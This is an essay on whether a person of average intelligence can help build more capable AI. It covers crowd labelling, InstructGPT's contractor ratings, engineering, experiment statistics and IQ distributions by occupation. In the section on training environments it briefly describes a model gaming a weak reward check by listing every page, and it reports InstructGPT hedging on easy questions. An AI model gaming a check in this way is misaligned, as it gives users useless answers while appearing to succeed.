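# Whether an average human is intelligent enough to contribute to building more capable AI systems

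## What the question asks

The question is whether a person of ordinary intelligence, near the middle of the adult population, could help make AI systems more capable. Helping can mean anything from grading a chatbot's answers for an hourly wage to inventing a design that nearly every laboratory adopts. "Intelligent enough" can mean able to help this week, able to help after years of teaching, or able enough that a company would choose them over every other applicant. People who disagree about the question often just have different meanings in mind. The answer is plainly yes on the loosest meaning of both terms and very probably no on the strictest.

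### How developers make a model more capable

Developers build today's general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, through deep learning rather than by writing rules for the models to follow. A training program runs an enormous number of examples through a large network of simple computing units. When the network makes mistakes, the program adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights.

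The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the technology, divides AI development into stages. Developers and data workers first collect text, images and audio and clean them, removing duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of these examples, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, it learns from a narrower set of examples, and it also receives numerical rewards when people prefer its answer or a program confirms that its mathematics or code is correct. Engineers then turn the model into a usable AI system by connecting it to tools such as web search. Computing power (known as compute), data and specialised labour bring the cost of building a leading system from scratch to hundreds of millions of dollars.

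Much of the research consists of experiments around those stages. Suppose someone suspects that a model would learn more if its training data held fewer near-copies of the same web page. An engineer writes a filter to remove them. The team trains two small models, one on the filtered data and one on the original, and runs both through the same evaluation, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If the model trained on filtered data scores higher by more than chance would explain, someone still has to judge whether the gain will hold in a far larger model and whether to use the filter in the expensive run.

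"More capable" means that a system completes more kinds of task, or harder and longer ones, or the same ones with fewer mistakes. A nicer app or a cheaper subscription does not count. Developers used to make systems more capable mostly by using larger models, more data and more compute in the initial training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the system is used. Algorithmic progress also counts. It means improving methods so that the same capability takes less compute, and developers can use the saved compute for a stronger model.

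### What counts as a contribution

An AI company also needs people who raise money, hire staff and manage the offices. If their work counts, the answer is obviously yes. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) draws a more useful boundary by defining AI research and development as "scientific and engineering work that improves the capabilities of AI systems". This includes collecting data and designing better chips as well as inventing algorithms. The report, from a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025, lists fundraising and office management separately, as functions the core work depends on.

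Within that boundary, "contribute" still has at least three readings. The weakest is doing some task that the work needs. A stronger one is making a positive marginal contribution, which means that one more person's work improves the result, given everyone and everything already at work. The strongest is making a contribution that few others could have made.

A data labeller might spend the day marking which of two chatbot answers is better, a task that developers need done. One more labeller probably adds a little if the labels are accurate, but careless labels teach the model the wrong thing and can make the marginal contribution negative. Developers are also shifting towards synthetic data, which programs generate, and this presumably lowers the value of another labeller. Most labelling fails the test of rarity because somebody else could do it equally well. But some people can supply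 examples that hardly anybody else can, for reasons that have little to do with intelligence, such as being fluent in a language with almost no written texts online.

A competent engineer is a harder case. Toner and colleagues list the typical tasks of a research engineer: writing the code for an experiment, watching that it does not crash, fixing bugs, finding ways to make it run faster, building datasets and simulated environments. The work needs all of them. Whether one more engineer speeds anything up depends on where the bottleneck is. Computer scientists have a formula for this, Amdahl's law, which Toner and colleagues apply to automation but which holds just as well for extra staff. If a fraction *p* of a project's time goes on one activity, and that activity becomes *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

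1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. Say coding takes 40% of the time between an idea and a result, and waiting for chips and thinking take up the rest. Doubling the speed of coding then makes the project 1.25 times as fast. Even instantaneous coding would only make it about 1.67 times as fast. A perfectly good engineer who joins a team that is short of chips may therefore add very little, and an engineer whose failed experiments use up chips that a colleague needed may subtract something. None of that reflects on the engineer's intelligence.

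Another case is the inventor of a widely adopted method. The standard example is the transformer, the network design now used in most leading general-purpose models. Its central mechanism, attention, helps a model focus on the most relevant parts of its input, such as the words that matter most to a sentence's meaning. An inventor like this clearly did a task that the work needed and made a positive difference. It is less clear that few others could have done it, because a method can be enormously valuable and still be something that a rival group would have found a year later. In that case, the inventor's own contribution was roughly a year's head start.

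### What counts as intelligent enough

Today, hardly anyone, however intelligent, could write the code that trains a large model. Whether a person can do a task now depends mostly on what they have already learned, so it is little evidence of their intelligence, except for tasks like simple labelling that need only a short briefing.

Whether an average human could contribute after years of good training is closer to what people usually have in mind than whether they could contribute today. Skycak's *How to get from high school math to cutting-edge ML/AI* describes such training in four stages, which are foundational mathematics, classical machine learning, deep learning, and current research. He wrote it after talking to people who work in software and had done well in school mathematics, some of them in advanced calculus courses, but still couldn't read the mathematics in recent papers.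 Even people with a head start evidently need much more training. His roadmap doesn't show how many people would complete it. Some tasks may have an ability floor, a level of ability below which a person could not do the task usefully even after good training. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5* raises this possibility for science in general, as a minimum IQ needed to enter the field.

Being able to get hired is a different kind of standard, because it depends on who else applies. The Fellows Program of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives engineers and researchers funding and mentors for work on AI safety. *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, the company's call for its 2026 rounds, reports that over 80% of fellows in the first cohort produced papers and more than 40% joined Anthropic full time. A later Anthropic advertisement puts the share of fellows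 in earlier cohorts who received a full-time offer at 25–50%. Some of those who did not join will have preferred to go elsewhere, and Anthropic mentions many who went on to safety work at other organisations. But a well-trained fellow who works for four months under a mentor, finishes a paper and gets no offer has still shown that they can do the kind of research the company wants. Fellows are already a selected group and their subject is safety, so the example shows only that ability and hiring are separate, not that an average person could have written the paper.

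Companies can reject applicants however able they are. *For every 10 jobs, there are 2,539 applicants* (Royle, 2026) reports that ratio from a large hiring platform, for employers in general rather than AI companies in particular. Even if all 2,539 could do the job well, 2,529 would not get it. Each person can apply for many jobs, so their odds of getting at least one are much better than that. But someone judged "not good enough to be hired" at a very popular company may have been rejected only because it had too few places.

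### The IQ scale

Psychologists use IQ scores to estimate general cognitive ability, which is whatever different mental tests measure in common. By convention, the mean score is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15 points. Scores follow a bell-shaped normal distribution fairly closely, so each score corresponds to a percentile, the percentage of people who score lower.

| IQ score | Standard deviations above the mean | Percentile | Share of people above | Roughly one person in |
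|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 50th | 50% | 2 |
| 115 | 1 | 84th | 16% | 6 |
| 130 | 2 | 98th | 2.3% | 44 |
| 145 | 3 | 99.9th | 0.13% | 740 |

About half of all adults score between 90 and 110. The bottom row of the table deserves some caution. A test maker who tried a new test on two thousand people would expect fewer than three to score above 145, so claims about scores that high depend heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

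An IQ score ranks a person's test performance against other people's. Someone who scores 140 is not 40% more intelligent than someone who scores 100, and we can't work out from the scale alone how much ability a job requires. An average score doesn't represent a fixed level of ability either, because test makers kept resetting the mean to 100 as performance rose by about one standard deviation over some fifty years of the twentieth century. Psychologists disagree about what that rise means.

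*A Minimal Theory of Creative Ability* ranks IQ tests among the best tests psychology has produced, because people get similar scores when they retake them and the scores predict success at school. People who do well on one part of an IQ test also tend to do well on the others, and this pattern is the basis for the idea of a general factor, *g*. What *g* is remains an open question. *Intelligence*, a 1996 task-force report for the American Psychological Association by Neisser, Boodoo and colleagues, lists proposals ranging from a statistical regularity to a kind of mental energy.

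The same task force also described what the tests leave out. Drawing on the work of the psychologist Robert Sternberg, Neisser and colleagues describe the typical test problem as one that somebody else has formulated, that is clearly defined, that comes with all the information needed and that has a single right answer. Practical problems tend to be vague, and the solver has to notice them and then look for information. Fixing a known bug in training code looks a fair amount like a test problem, while deciding which experiment to run next looks much more like a practical one. In one study that the task force cites, the most skilled bettors on harness races reasoned with an implicit model of up to seven interacting variables, yet their success did not correlate with their IQ. A test score does not measure everything that research demands, but the study covers one narrow domain and other psychologists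 have disputed the research on practical intelligence, so this evidence does not show that IQ matters little for research.

Ordinary tests also measure what a person can do unaided on the day. The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky called attention to the level a child might reach with suitable help, which Neisser and colleagues note that standard tests don't measure. "Dynamic" testing, in which the examiner gives graded hints, is meant to measure it. The difference between what someone can do unaided and with help is the same as the difference between what they can do today and after training.

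### Two different averages

In this question, an average human is an adult near the middle of the whole population in general cognitive ability, with an IQ of about 100. The median frontier researcher is the person of middle ability among the technical staff at a leading AI company. People often confuse the two, usually by using a phrase like "just an average researcher".

Companies filter this second group several times. According to the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, Anthropic and OpenAI almost certainly have the most competition for jobs in the technology industry. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews*, citing Bloomberg Businessweek, describes up to five rounds of interviews and tests. Anthropic requires no background in machine learning for its Residency programme, and notes that many of its senior researchers began as physicists, mathematicians, neuroscientists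 or software engineers, but the people it invites to apply are professors in quantitative subjects, founders of technical companies and staff-level engineers. Not everybody at an AI company belongs to this group. Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted open positions and found that 31% of Anthropic's and 28% of OpenAI's were in sales and related work.

The confusion harms individuals. In the online forum thread *Don't have a high enough IQ for physics*, electronquark, an undergraduate with reported scores of 125 to 130, considered giving up because the average at elite institutions was supposedly 140 to 150. Others doubted the online tests behind such numbers, but a score of 125, if accurate, is higher than about 95% of the population. Someone near the bottom of a highly selected group can still be far above the average human, so we can't draw direct conclusions about a person with an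 IQ of 100 from a finding about what separates the best researchers from their colleagues.

### Who asks

People considering a career in AI mostly want to know whether they could learn the work and then get a job. The range of relevant jobs may be wider than they assume. *Do I need a Ph.D. to work in machine learning?* says that a Ph.D. isn't necessary and that research scientists hold only a very small portion of the field's jobs. Historians of the field care more about rarity, since they want to know whether progress came from a few irreplaceable people or would have happened anyway with more compute and more workers.

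Forecasters have a third reason to ask, because AI systems about as able as an ordinary person might work on building better ones. They disagree about how much such systems would achieve. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) sets out the argument that the distance from an average person to Einstein is trivial compared with the distance from mouse to chimpanzee, whereas *Why Computers Won't Make Themselves* (2021) objects that an average programmer is not guaranteed to make the breakthrough that a smarter AI would require. Forecasters need to know how much a very large number of ordinary workers would add. They can ignore the competition for jobs, since a company with enough compute does not have to choose between copies of a program.

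## The work behind a more capable model, from labelling data to setting direction

Some people who make models more capable rate answers, some fix crashed programs, and a few decide what everybody else should work on. Ordered roughly from least to most training required, the main kinds of work are labelling and rating, collecting and filtering data, testing, software and infrastructure, running experiments, proposing methods, and setting direction. However, a good test of a model's medical knowledge takes more training to write than a routine piece of software. One person often does several of these jobs in the same week.

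Labelling is the clearest example of people contributing without research training, and researchers have described two older labelling projects in unusual detail.

### How crowd workers labelled ImageNet

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how researchers and paid workers built ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs introduced in 2009. Researchers gathered candidate photographs for each category by entering its name and synonyms into image search engines in several languages. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks, then saw a batch of these photographs beside the category's definition and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the ones that contained the object. A worker who had never heard of a whippet could do this by reading the definition, looking carefully and answering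 honestly.

Workers made mistakes, and some ignored the instructions, so the researchers had several people judge each photograph independently and accepted it only if a convincing majority said yes. Suppose each worker is right 90% of the time and their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. The chance that at least three of five workers are right is

10(0.9)³(0.1)² + 5(0.9)⁴(0.1) + (0.9)⁵ ≈ 0.99

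If each worker is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of five is right about 94% of the time. In practice, one confusing photograph fools many people, so voting is less accurate than that. The researchers therefore asked for more votes on harder categories. Five people might need to agree that a photograph shows a Burmese cat, but far fewer that it shows a cat. To set the number for each category, they had at least ten people vote on a sample of its photographs, then used a simple program to estimate how much agreement the rest needed. When an independent group checked 80 of the categories, 99.7% of the accepted photographs were correct.

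Drawing a box around each object is harder than answering a yes-or-no question, so the researchers split the job. One worker drew a single box, another checked that it was tight, and a third checked that every object had a box. In a trial on ten categories, 99.2% of the boxes were accurate. People with no special training could do this work because someone with a lot of training had divided it into tasks they could manage and arranged those tasks so that workers usually caught each other's mistakes.

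Mechanical Turk suited a project of this size because people all over the world used it. By August 2014 the collection held more than 14 million photographs in almost 22,000 categories, and an annual competition used over a million of them, in 1,000 categories. The organisers modelled it on an earlier competition, which in 2010 had 20 categories and about 20,000 photographs, few enough for a small group to label.

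In 2012 a deep neural network won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin, and much of the field soon moved to deep learning. *Deep Neural Networks for Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2021) credits both the large dataset and graphics chips that had become powerful enough. Somebody also had to design the network, so labels alone weren't sufficient. But the network still needed labelled examples to learn from, and no research group could have produced that many on its own.

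### How contractors' ratings shaped InstructGPT

InstructGPT, a family of language models from 2022, is also outdated, although developers still train models on people's preferences. OpenAI started from GPT-3, which had learned to continue text from the internet and was often bad at doing what people asked. When someone requested, in French, a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories.

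For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through a freelancing website and a data-labelling company. The contractors read a user's request, worked out what the user probably wanted, and scored each of several answers from 1 to 7. They also answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer made something up, and then ranked the answers from best to worst. At other times they wrote requests and good answers themselves. They had detailed written instructions, and researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room.

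The contractors' work entered the model at two points. First, the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the answers that contractors had written, using about 13,000 requests. Then they used the rankings to train a separate reward model, which takes a request and an answer and gives the answer a numerical score. A contractor who ranks *K* answers has compared *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so ranking four answers gives 6 comparisons and ranking nine gives 36. For each pair, the reward model predicts the probability that the contractor preferred answer A to answer B as

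1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the two scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions match the contractors' choices as well as possible. Finally, the language model wrote answers to about 31,000 further requests, the reward model scored them, and the training program made high-scoring answers more likely. In this way the preferences of 40 people affected answers that none of them had ever read.

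The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which also had 175 billion weights, in 85% of comparisons. When GPT-3 was given examples in its instructions, they still preferred InstructGPT in 71%. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the full GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. On tasks where an answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT models made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. The final training of the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

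The labellers who graded InstructGPT had also helped train it, so Ouyang and colleagues hired others who had supplied no training data. This second group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. A more serious problem is that training on the ratings lowered scores on some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, and mixing some of the original training text back in only partly fixed this. The ratings made the model much better at doing what people asked, probably mostly by drawing on what GPT-3 had already learned.

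The researchers chose these contractors with a screening test that measured, among other things, how often a candidate ranked answers the way the researchers did, with a loose cutoff at 75% agreement. In a voluntary survey that 19 labellers completed, about nine in ten had a university degree, though none had a doctorate. The project therefore shows that the work needs no research training, but because the labellers were much better educated than the average adult, it doesn't show that people with an IQ of 100 can do it.

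There is also some evidence that the screening mattered little for consistency. The contractors agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, and the second group of labellers, who had not taken the test, agreed on 77%. On an earlier project about summaries, researchers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The comparison is loose because that task was different and narrower, but it provides no evidence that research experience makes people more consistent at judging which answer is better.

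### Human data in 2026

Developers in 2026 need fewer people to say which of two ordinary answers is better, because models can do much of that. Toner and colleagues describe how developers now use language models on a massive scale to judge the output of other models when filtering training data, training for safety and grading solutions to problems.

Human judgment has become more valuable on questions that most people lack the expertise to evaluate. In 2022 OpenAI generally told its contractors to skip a request if they lacked the expertise to evaluate the answers. Strong models now most need correction on some of those requests. Almost anybody can tell that an answer is rude or ignores the question, but very few people can tell which of two plausible opinions on company tax is wrong. Data companies have therefore recruited doctors, lawyers, accountants and programmers to write difficult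 questions, correct answers and draw up marking schemes.

Professionals also write training environments, which are simulated settings where a model attempts a task and receives a reward if it succeeds. An accountant might prepare a set of books with one hidden error and a way to check whether the model found it. The check is the difficult part. If it accepts any answer that names the right page, the model may learn to list every page, and nobody may notice until real customers get useless answers. Models are taking over some of this work too. Toner and colleagues describe a workshop where an employee of a leading AI company said he had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand environments, far more than he could have made alone.

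Headcount and pay in this market are hard to estimate reliably because developers and the firms that recruit for them publish few figures that outsiders can check. In the InstructGPT survey, though, 17 of the 19 labellers agreed that their pay was fair.

The shift is bad news on the whole for an average human, because models first take over the tasks that need only careful reading. But expertise is distinct from general cognitive ability. A developer who wants a model to give good advice on wiring a house needs somebody who has wired a lot of houses, and an electrician of average intelligence with twenty years' experience knows things about that job that a brilliant physicist doesn't.

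### Whether labellers build anything

Someone might object that labellers supply material for a model but don't build it. On this view, the contractors didn't build InstructGPT, because they didn't choose the training method, couldn't change the instructions, and never touched the code.

When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict it accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged on easy questions partly because they had told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. The labellers followed that instruction, and the reward model learned the preference from their judgements. In this case, the researchers seem to have been the main influence on the model's behaviour.

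InstructGPT's behaviour still depended on how labellers applied their instructions. The model had the same design as GPT-3 and differed only in its further training on human data. Labellers wrote the answers that the model learned to imitate. They also wrote about 11,300 of the 12,700 requests in the set of demonstrations, although the researchers made several examples out of some of them. Two labellers given the same instructions disagreed in over a quarter of comparisons, so the instructions had not settled those cases. Some of the disagreements will have been due to carelessness, but in the others the labeller's own judgment decided what the model learned.

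In another experiment, the researchers split the labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and tested how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for labellers whose ratings they had been trained on. Guessing would give 50%. So a reward model could have learned most of what any one labeller taught it from the other labellers.

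The objection therefore holds only if contributing means doing something few others could have done. Bricklayers who follow an architect's drawings still build the house, even though the firm could have hired others.

### Collecting and filtering data

Someone who collects training data writes programs to gather it, reads samples of the results, and makes rules about what to throw out. For InstructGPT, researchers removed requests that began with the same long passage as another, kept no more than 200 from any one user, and filtered out those containing personal details. When the ImageNet team wanted photographs with several objects in them, they searched for phrases such as "kitchenette" and "Australian zoo". Thinking of "Australian zoo" took no mathematics, but it did require understanding why a photograph with one large animal in the middle would teach a model little about finding several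 objects in a crowded scene.

Mistakes in this work are easy to make and can go unnoticed for weeks. A program with a badly chosen filter usually runs to the end without an error message, and the damage appears only when the trained model is unexpectedly weak at something. Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier research in which attempts to make models less toxic also made them worse at modelling text from under-represented groups, because of prejudiced associations in the training data. Besides basic programming, preventing such mistakes mostly takes the patience to read a lot of raw data and notice what looks wrong.

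More senior staff do this work too. For Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their work. One pointed out that creating and improving datasets takes significant research effort. A typical task is to change the mixture of sources in the training data, train a model on the new mixture, and see what improves.

### Testing

Testers find or write tasks, decide what counts as a correct answer, run the model, and read what it got wrong. One of Owen's interviewees described looking through results for holes. If a model gets half of a group of questions wrong, the tester might find that one recurring mistake explains most of the failures. That finding is more useful to the developers than the score, because they can work on correcting the mistake.

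Faults in a test are hard to see because a faulty test still produces a believable score. The answer key may be wrong. The ImageNet organisers checked 1,500 of their test photographs by hand and found five mistakes. The test questions may also have appeared in the training data. OpenAI guarded against this by testing InstructGPT on requests from customers who had contributed nothing to the training data. If the researchers had divided all requests at random, near-copies of one customer's request could have ended up in both the training and test sets, making the score too high.

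Designing a test requires the suspicion that comes with experience, but much of the work of testing does not. The contractors who supplied ratings for InstructGPT also carried out its main evaluations. Four of Owen's interviewees had helped to develop large language models, and one of those four worked mainly on evaluating finished models.

### Software and infrastructure

All eight of Owen's interviewees described engineering and debugging (finding and removing faults in code) as important and time-consuming. Owen separates prototype engineering (writing a first working version of an idea) from performance engineering (making an existing system run faster or use less memory). Large developers also need people to maintain the clusters of thousands of connected chips on which they train models.

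Much of this work is methodical. One interviewee described how they would debug a program that failed to load a saved model correctly. They would first run it on a single machine and compare the result with one known to be right, then bring back the complications one at a time until the fault returned. Another said that debugging takes up about 70% of coding time, if it includes everything after the first failure.

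Errors are much harder to fix when they don't stop the program. If a program stops with an error message, the engineer knows roughly where to look, and somebody else has often had the same problem and described the solution online. But a program can also finish and give slightly wrong numbers. One interviewee described getting mathematically wrong results with no explicit fault, and called that sort of problem very hard to debug. To recognise it, an engineer has to know what the numbers should have been, which takes some mathematics as well as programming. At the most demanding end of the work, another interviewee had reverse-engineered the design of chips to write code that ran faster on them.

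The title "engineer" covers both routine skilled work, which follows known methods, and work that few professional programmers could do. AI agents have taken over much of the routine work at leading companies, which affects who is worth hiring for it but not whether a trained person could do it.

### Running an experiment

Research experience matters more once someone has to run experiments and interpret the results. For example, an engineer might want to know whether a small language model would learn better with a higher learning rate, the setting that controls how far the training program adjusts the model's weights after each batch of examples.

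The engineer first has to settle what result would count as an improvement. The usual measure is the loss on text that the model has not seen in training. If the text has *N* words and the model gave the word that actually came next in position *i* a probability of *p_i*, then

loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p_N*)

A model that gives high probabilities to the right words has a low loss. (Real models predict pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) Choosing loss as the measure requires a basic understanding of how language models learn, which an introductory course provides.

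Changing the setting takes a few seconds once the engineer has found the right line in a file. The skill is in carefully keeping everything else the same, including the data, the size of the model and the length of training. If the engineer also updates a software library, they won't know which change made the difference.

Training also involves chance. A random seed, a number the engineer supplies, determines the model's starting weights and the order in which it meets the examples. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds end with slightly different losses, so the engineer trains five models with each learning rate. Running them takes some scripting ability and a willingness to check that nothing has crashed. Suppose the results are as follows.

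| Seed | Loss, old setting | Loss, new setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.412 | 3.401 |
| 2 | 3.398 | 3.389 |
| 3 | 3.405 | 3.407 |
| 4 | 3.421 | 3.396 |
| 5 | 3.409 | 3.392 |
| Mean | 3.409 | 3.397 |

An engineer who had run only seed 3 would have concluded that the new setting was slightly worse, and one who had run only seed 4 would have seen an improvement twice as large as the average.

The mean loss fell by 0.012. To judge whether that could be noise, the engineer compares it with how much the runs vary on their own. The standard deviations are about 0.0085 for the old setting and 0.0072 for the new one. The standard error of the difference, which is the typical amount by which chance alone would move the gap between two averages of five runs, is

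√(0.0085²/5 + 0.0072²/5) ≈ 0.005

The gap is about 2.4 times as large as that. With five runs on each side, the ratio usually has to be at least 2.3, so the result just passes. The 95% confidence interval, a range of improvements that fit the data reasonably well, goes from about 0.0005 to 0.0235, so the true improvement could be almost zero or about twice what was measured. This is first-year statistics, and plenty of software can do the arithmetic.

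The software doesn't account for how many other settings the engineer tried. The result is mildly encouraging if this was the only one, but it means very little if this was the best of twenty, since about one in twenty useless changes should pass such a test by luck. A sensible next step is to train ten more models with each setting. With fifteen runs per setting, the standard error would fall to about 0.003, and a real improvement of 0.012 would stand out clearly. If the gap shrank to 0.002 instead, the engineer should treat the first result as noise and move on. This step requires honesty about how many settings one has tried as much as it requires statistics, and people who are excellent at mathematics sometimes lack that honesty.

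The engineer then has to decide whether the result will hold in the large model, which the ten or thirty runs can't show. Larger models often need lower learning rates, so an improvement in a small model may disappear or reverse in a model a thousand times the size. Nobody can afford to train the large model fifteen times to find out. The engineer can test a few sizes in between, but predicting the result at full size remains a judgment. Small experiments can also wrongly rule out methods that would work in a large model. One of Owen's interviewees mentioned new training methods that had never worked on small models but did work on very large ones.

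Running experiments on a large cluster also involves scheduling and monitoring them. One interviewee kept a spreadsheet of planned experiments and when each would run. Another described preparing many experiments, launching them, and making sure that none failed midway because of a fault in the cluster or the code. Only two of the eight interviewees described this as a distinct and significant part of the work, and people who ran small experiments barely mentioned it.

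### Proposing methods and setting direction

A person who proposes methods reads other people's work, looks for a weakness in current models, thinks of a change that might fix it, and builds the simplest version that could show whether it helps. Failures are harder to interpret than in any of the work described so far. If the new method fails, the idea may be bad, the code may contain a bug that produces no error message, or the model may have been too small. An inexperienced researcher can drop a good idea after two weeks because of a bug they never discover.

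Formal qualifications are a poor guide to who can do this. According to *Do I need a Ph.D. to work in machine learning?*, OpenAI at one time asked research scientists only for a record of coming up with new ideas in machine learning and, optionally, experience of writing fast implementations of deep learning algorithms. Many other companies asked for a doctorate, mainly as a signal that the applicant was serious. In a 2017 survey by Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, about 16% of respondents who worked in data science had a doctorate, as did about 37% of those who earned over $200,000 a year. The job market has changed since then, and the survey covered data science in general rather than research at leading companies. OpenAI's requirement was also harder to meet than a doctorate, since many people with doctorates have never had a new idea that worked.

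Setting direction means deciding which problems a team should work on and which experiments get the chips. Doing this well is a large part of research taste. Owen's interviewees stressed that it matters enormously, and one said that if you choose an unimportant topic, the rest of the project will be unimportant too. Bad choices are hard to notice, because a team that spends six months on the wrong problem may still write good code, run clean experiments and publish a paper, and nobody sees the results of the project it didn't choose.

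A few people can also set direction for many. In research groups, a senior adviser often supplies the idea for a project, and a junior colleague works out and runs the experiments. InstructGPT gives a rough idea of the proportions. About 40 contractors labelled the data, and the paper lists 20 authors, of whom nine are primary authors and two led the teams. The numbers at a large developer today will be very different, and an author list never includes everyone who helped, but direction normally comes from a small fraction of the people involved.

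### Where the hours go

Work that needs the most judgment takes up little of a researcher's time. Six of Owen's eight interviewees emphasised that planning and forming hypotheses were extremely important, but their descriptions suggested that these took few dedicated hours compared with engineering and debugging. Interviewees disagreed about how much time they would save with a system able to carry out well-defined experiments. One, who had once spent at least a month programming variants of a single technique, estimated that it would take over 60% of their working time. Another thought it would save hours or days in a project of several months. The sample was small and selected for experience, and nobody timed the interviewees' work. Senior people also said that they spent less time on engineering as they moved into managing others.

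Outsiders mostly have to guess how researchers at leading AI companies spend their time. Thomas Kwa of METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, assumed in a July 2026 note that researchers had spent about half their time on coding before AI tools became useful. He calls this figure very uncertain and says it is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable.

Kwa uses the guess to estimate how much researchers' total output has risen. In the second quarter of 2026, contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In a standard economic model, if coding took a fraction β of a researcher's time and the amount of code rises by a factor of *M*, the researcher's total output rises by a factor of *M*^β. With *M* = 8, that factor is about 2.8 if β is 0.5, 1.9 if β is 0.3, and 4.3 if β is 0.7. These figures assume that the extra code is as useful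 as the old code. Kwa lists reasons to doubt that, such as AI agents writing longer code for the same purpose.

If the estimate of half is roughly right, much of the labour behind earlier models went into implementing what somebody had already decided to build. That leaves more room for contributors who never propose a new method than one might guess from the fame of a few inventors. But the people who did this work were a highly selected group, and they spent some of those hours on faults that produce no error message, which are the hardest to find. The figure therefore doesn't show how many of the hours an average human could have worked.

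How researchers divide their time now is even less certain. In a more general version of Kwa's model, coding could have fallen to 17% of their time or risen to 83%. It would have fallen if more code is of little use without more thinking, and risen if code can replace other work. Anthropic could narrow that range considerably by measuring how its researchers spend their time.

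## How much cognitive ability machine-learning work requires

An average human could do the engineering that takes up much of researchers' time only if average ability is enough to learn it. Those who doubt this are in effect claiming that the work requires a minimum IQ somewhere above 100. Psychologists haven't looked for that minimum directly, but they have studied the cognitive ability of people in similar jobs, how well test scores predict job performance, and who learns to program quickly.

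### The measured ability of programmers, engineers and scientists

Much of the American evidence comes from the Wisconsin Longitudinal Study, which followed 10,317 people who graduated from the state's high schools in 1957. *Meritocracy, Cognitive Ability, and the Sources of Occupational Success* (Hauser, 2002) used it to compare broad groups of occupations. Warne's *What is the average IQ of engineers?* reports that the groups' median IQs ranged from 92.4 to 118.7. Among men in the early 1990s, electrical engineers ranked third, behind doctors and college professors, and computer occupations were also near the top. Warne puts the engineering groups roughly in the mid-110s. He works for a company that sells an IQ test. The sample excludes everyone who dropped out of high school, and the men in computer jobs grew up well before machine-learning degrees existed.

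Wolfram (2023), in *(Not just) Intelligence stratifies the occupational hierarchy*, used a newer and more representative sample of about 29,000 people in the United Kingdom. Participants recalled lists of words, continued number series, solved everyday arithmetic problems, did repeated subtractions and named as many animals as they could in a minute. Wolfram excluded vets because they had an advantage in naming animals. Physical scientists had the highest average score, 114, and packers, bottlers and canners had the lowest, 87. Software developers averaged about 111, only slightly more than primary school teachers, who averaged about 109.

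These averages are approximate. A fifth of the occupations had fewer than about 17 people, so Wolfram combined each occupation's average with a prediction based on experts' ratings of the abilities, skills and knowledge the job requires. He gave the prediction more weight when he had fewer people, so his figure for a rare job is partly an estimate of how people score in jobs that experts consider similar. Short tests are also noisy, which pulls every group's average towards 100. Correcting for the noise would raise the average for software developers from 111 to about 113.

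The spread within each occupation matters more here than the average. Wolfram found that differences between occupations accounted for 24% of the variance in ability (variance is the square of the standard deviation). The other 76% lay between people in the same occupation, which gives a typical standard deviation within an occupation of

15 × √0.76 ≈ 13

compared with 15 for the whole population. Older studies found more sorting. Among white American soldiers in the Second World War, occupation accounted for 51% of the variance, which implies a spread of about 10.5 points. The table uses both figures to estimate how many people in each occupation score below 100, assuming that scores follow a bell curve.

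| Occupation | Average IQ | Below 100 if the SD is 13 | Below 100 if the SD is 10.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicists and astronomers | 114.0 | 14% | 9% |
| Mathematicians, actuaries and statisticians | 111.7 | 18% | 13% |
| Software developers | 110.8 | 20% | 15% |
| Electrical engineers | 109.4 | 23% | 19% |
| Systems administrators | 107.0 | 30% | 25% |

If these estimates are roughly right, between one in seven and one in five software developers have a below-average IQ. Assuming developers' IQs have a standard deviation of 13 points, an adult with an IQ of 100 is about four-fifths as likely as adults in general to be a software developer. Someone with an IQ of 124 is about two and a half times as likely, and someone with an IQ of 85 is about a quarter as likely.

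Both calculations assume a bell curve, though, which has no sharp lower edge. They show what the averages would mean if there were no strict minimum, so they can't be used as evidence that there is none.

### Why an occupation's average is not its floor

The average IQ of developers doesn't show that a person with an IQ of 100 can't program, because an occupation's average also depends on whom employers choose to hire. Robert Jordan, a college graduate, took the entrance test for the police in New London, Connecticut, in 1996 and scored the equivalent of an IQ of 125, according to a news story reprinted in Perimeter Primate's *Meritocracy testocracy jobs and IQ* (2012). The police refused to interview him because they thought people who scored too high would get bored and leave soon after expensive training, and a federal appeals court let the policy stand. The same story gave the average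 IQ of American police officers as about 104, but people with an IQ of 125 can still do police work.

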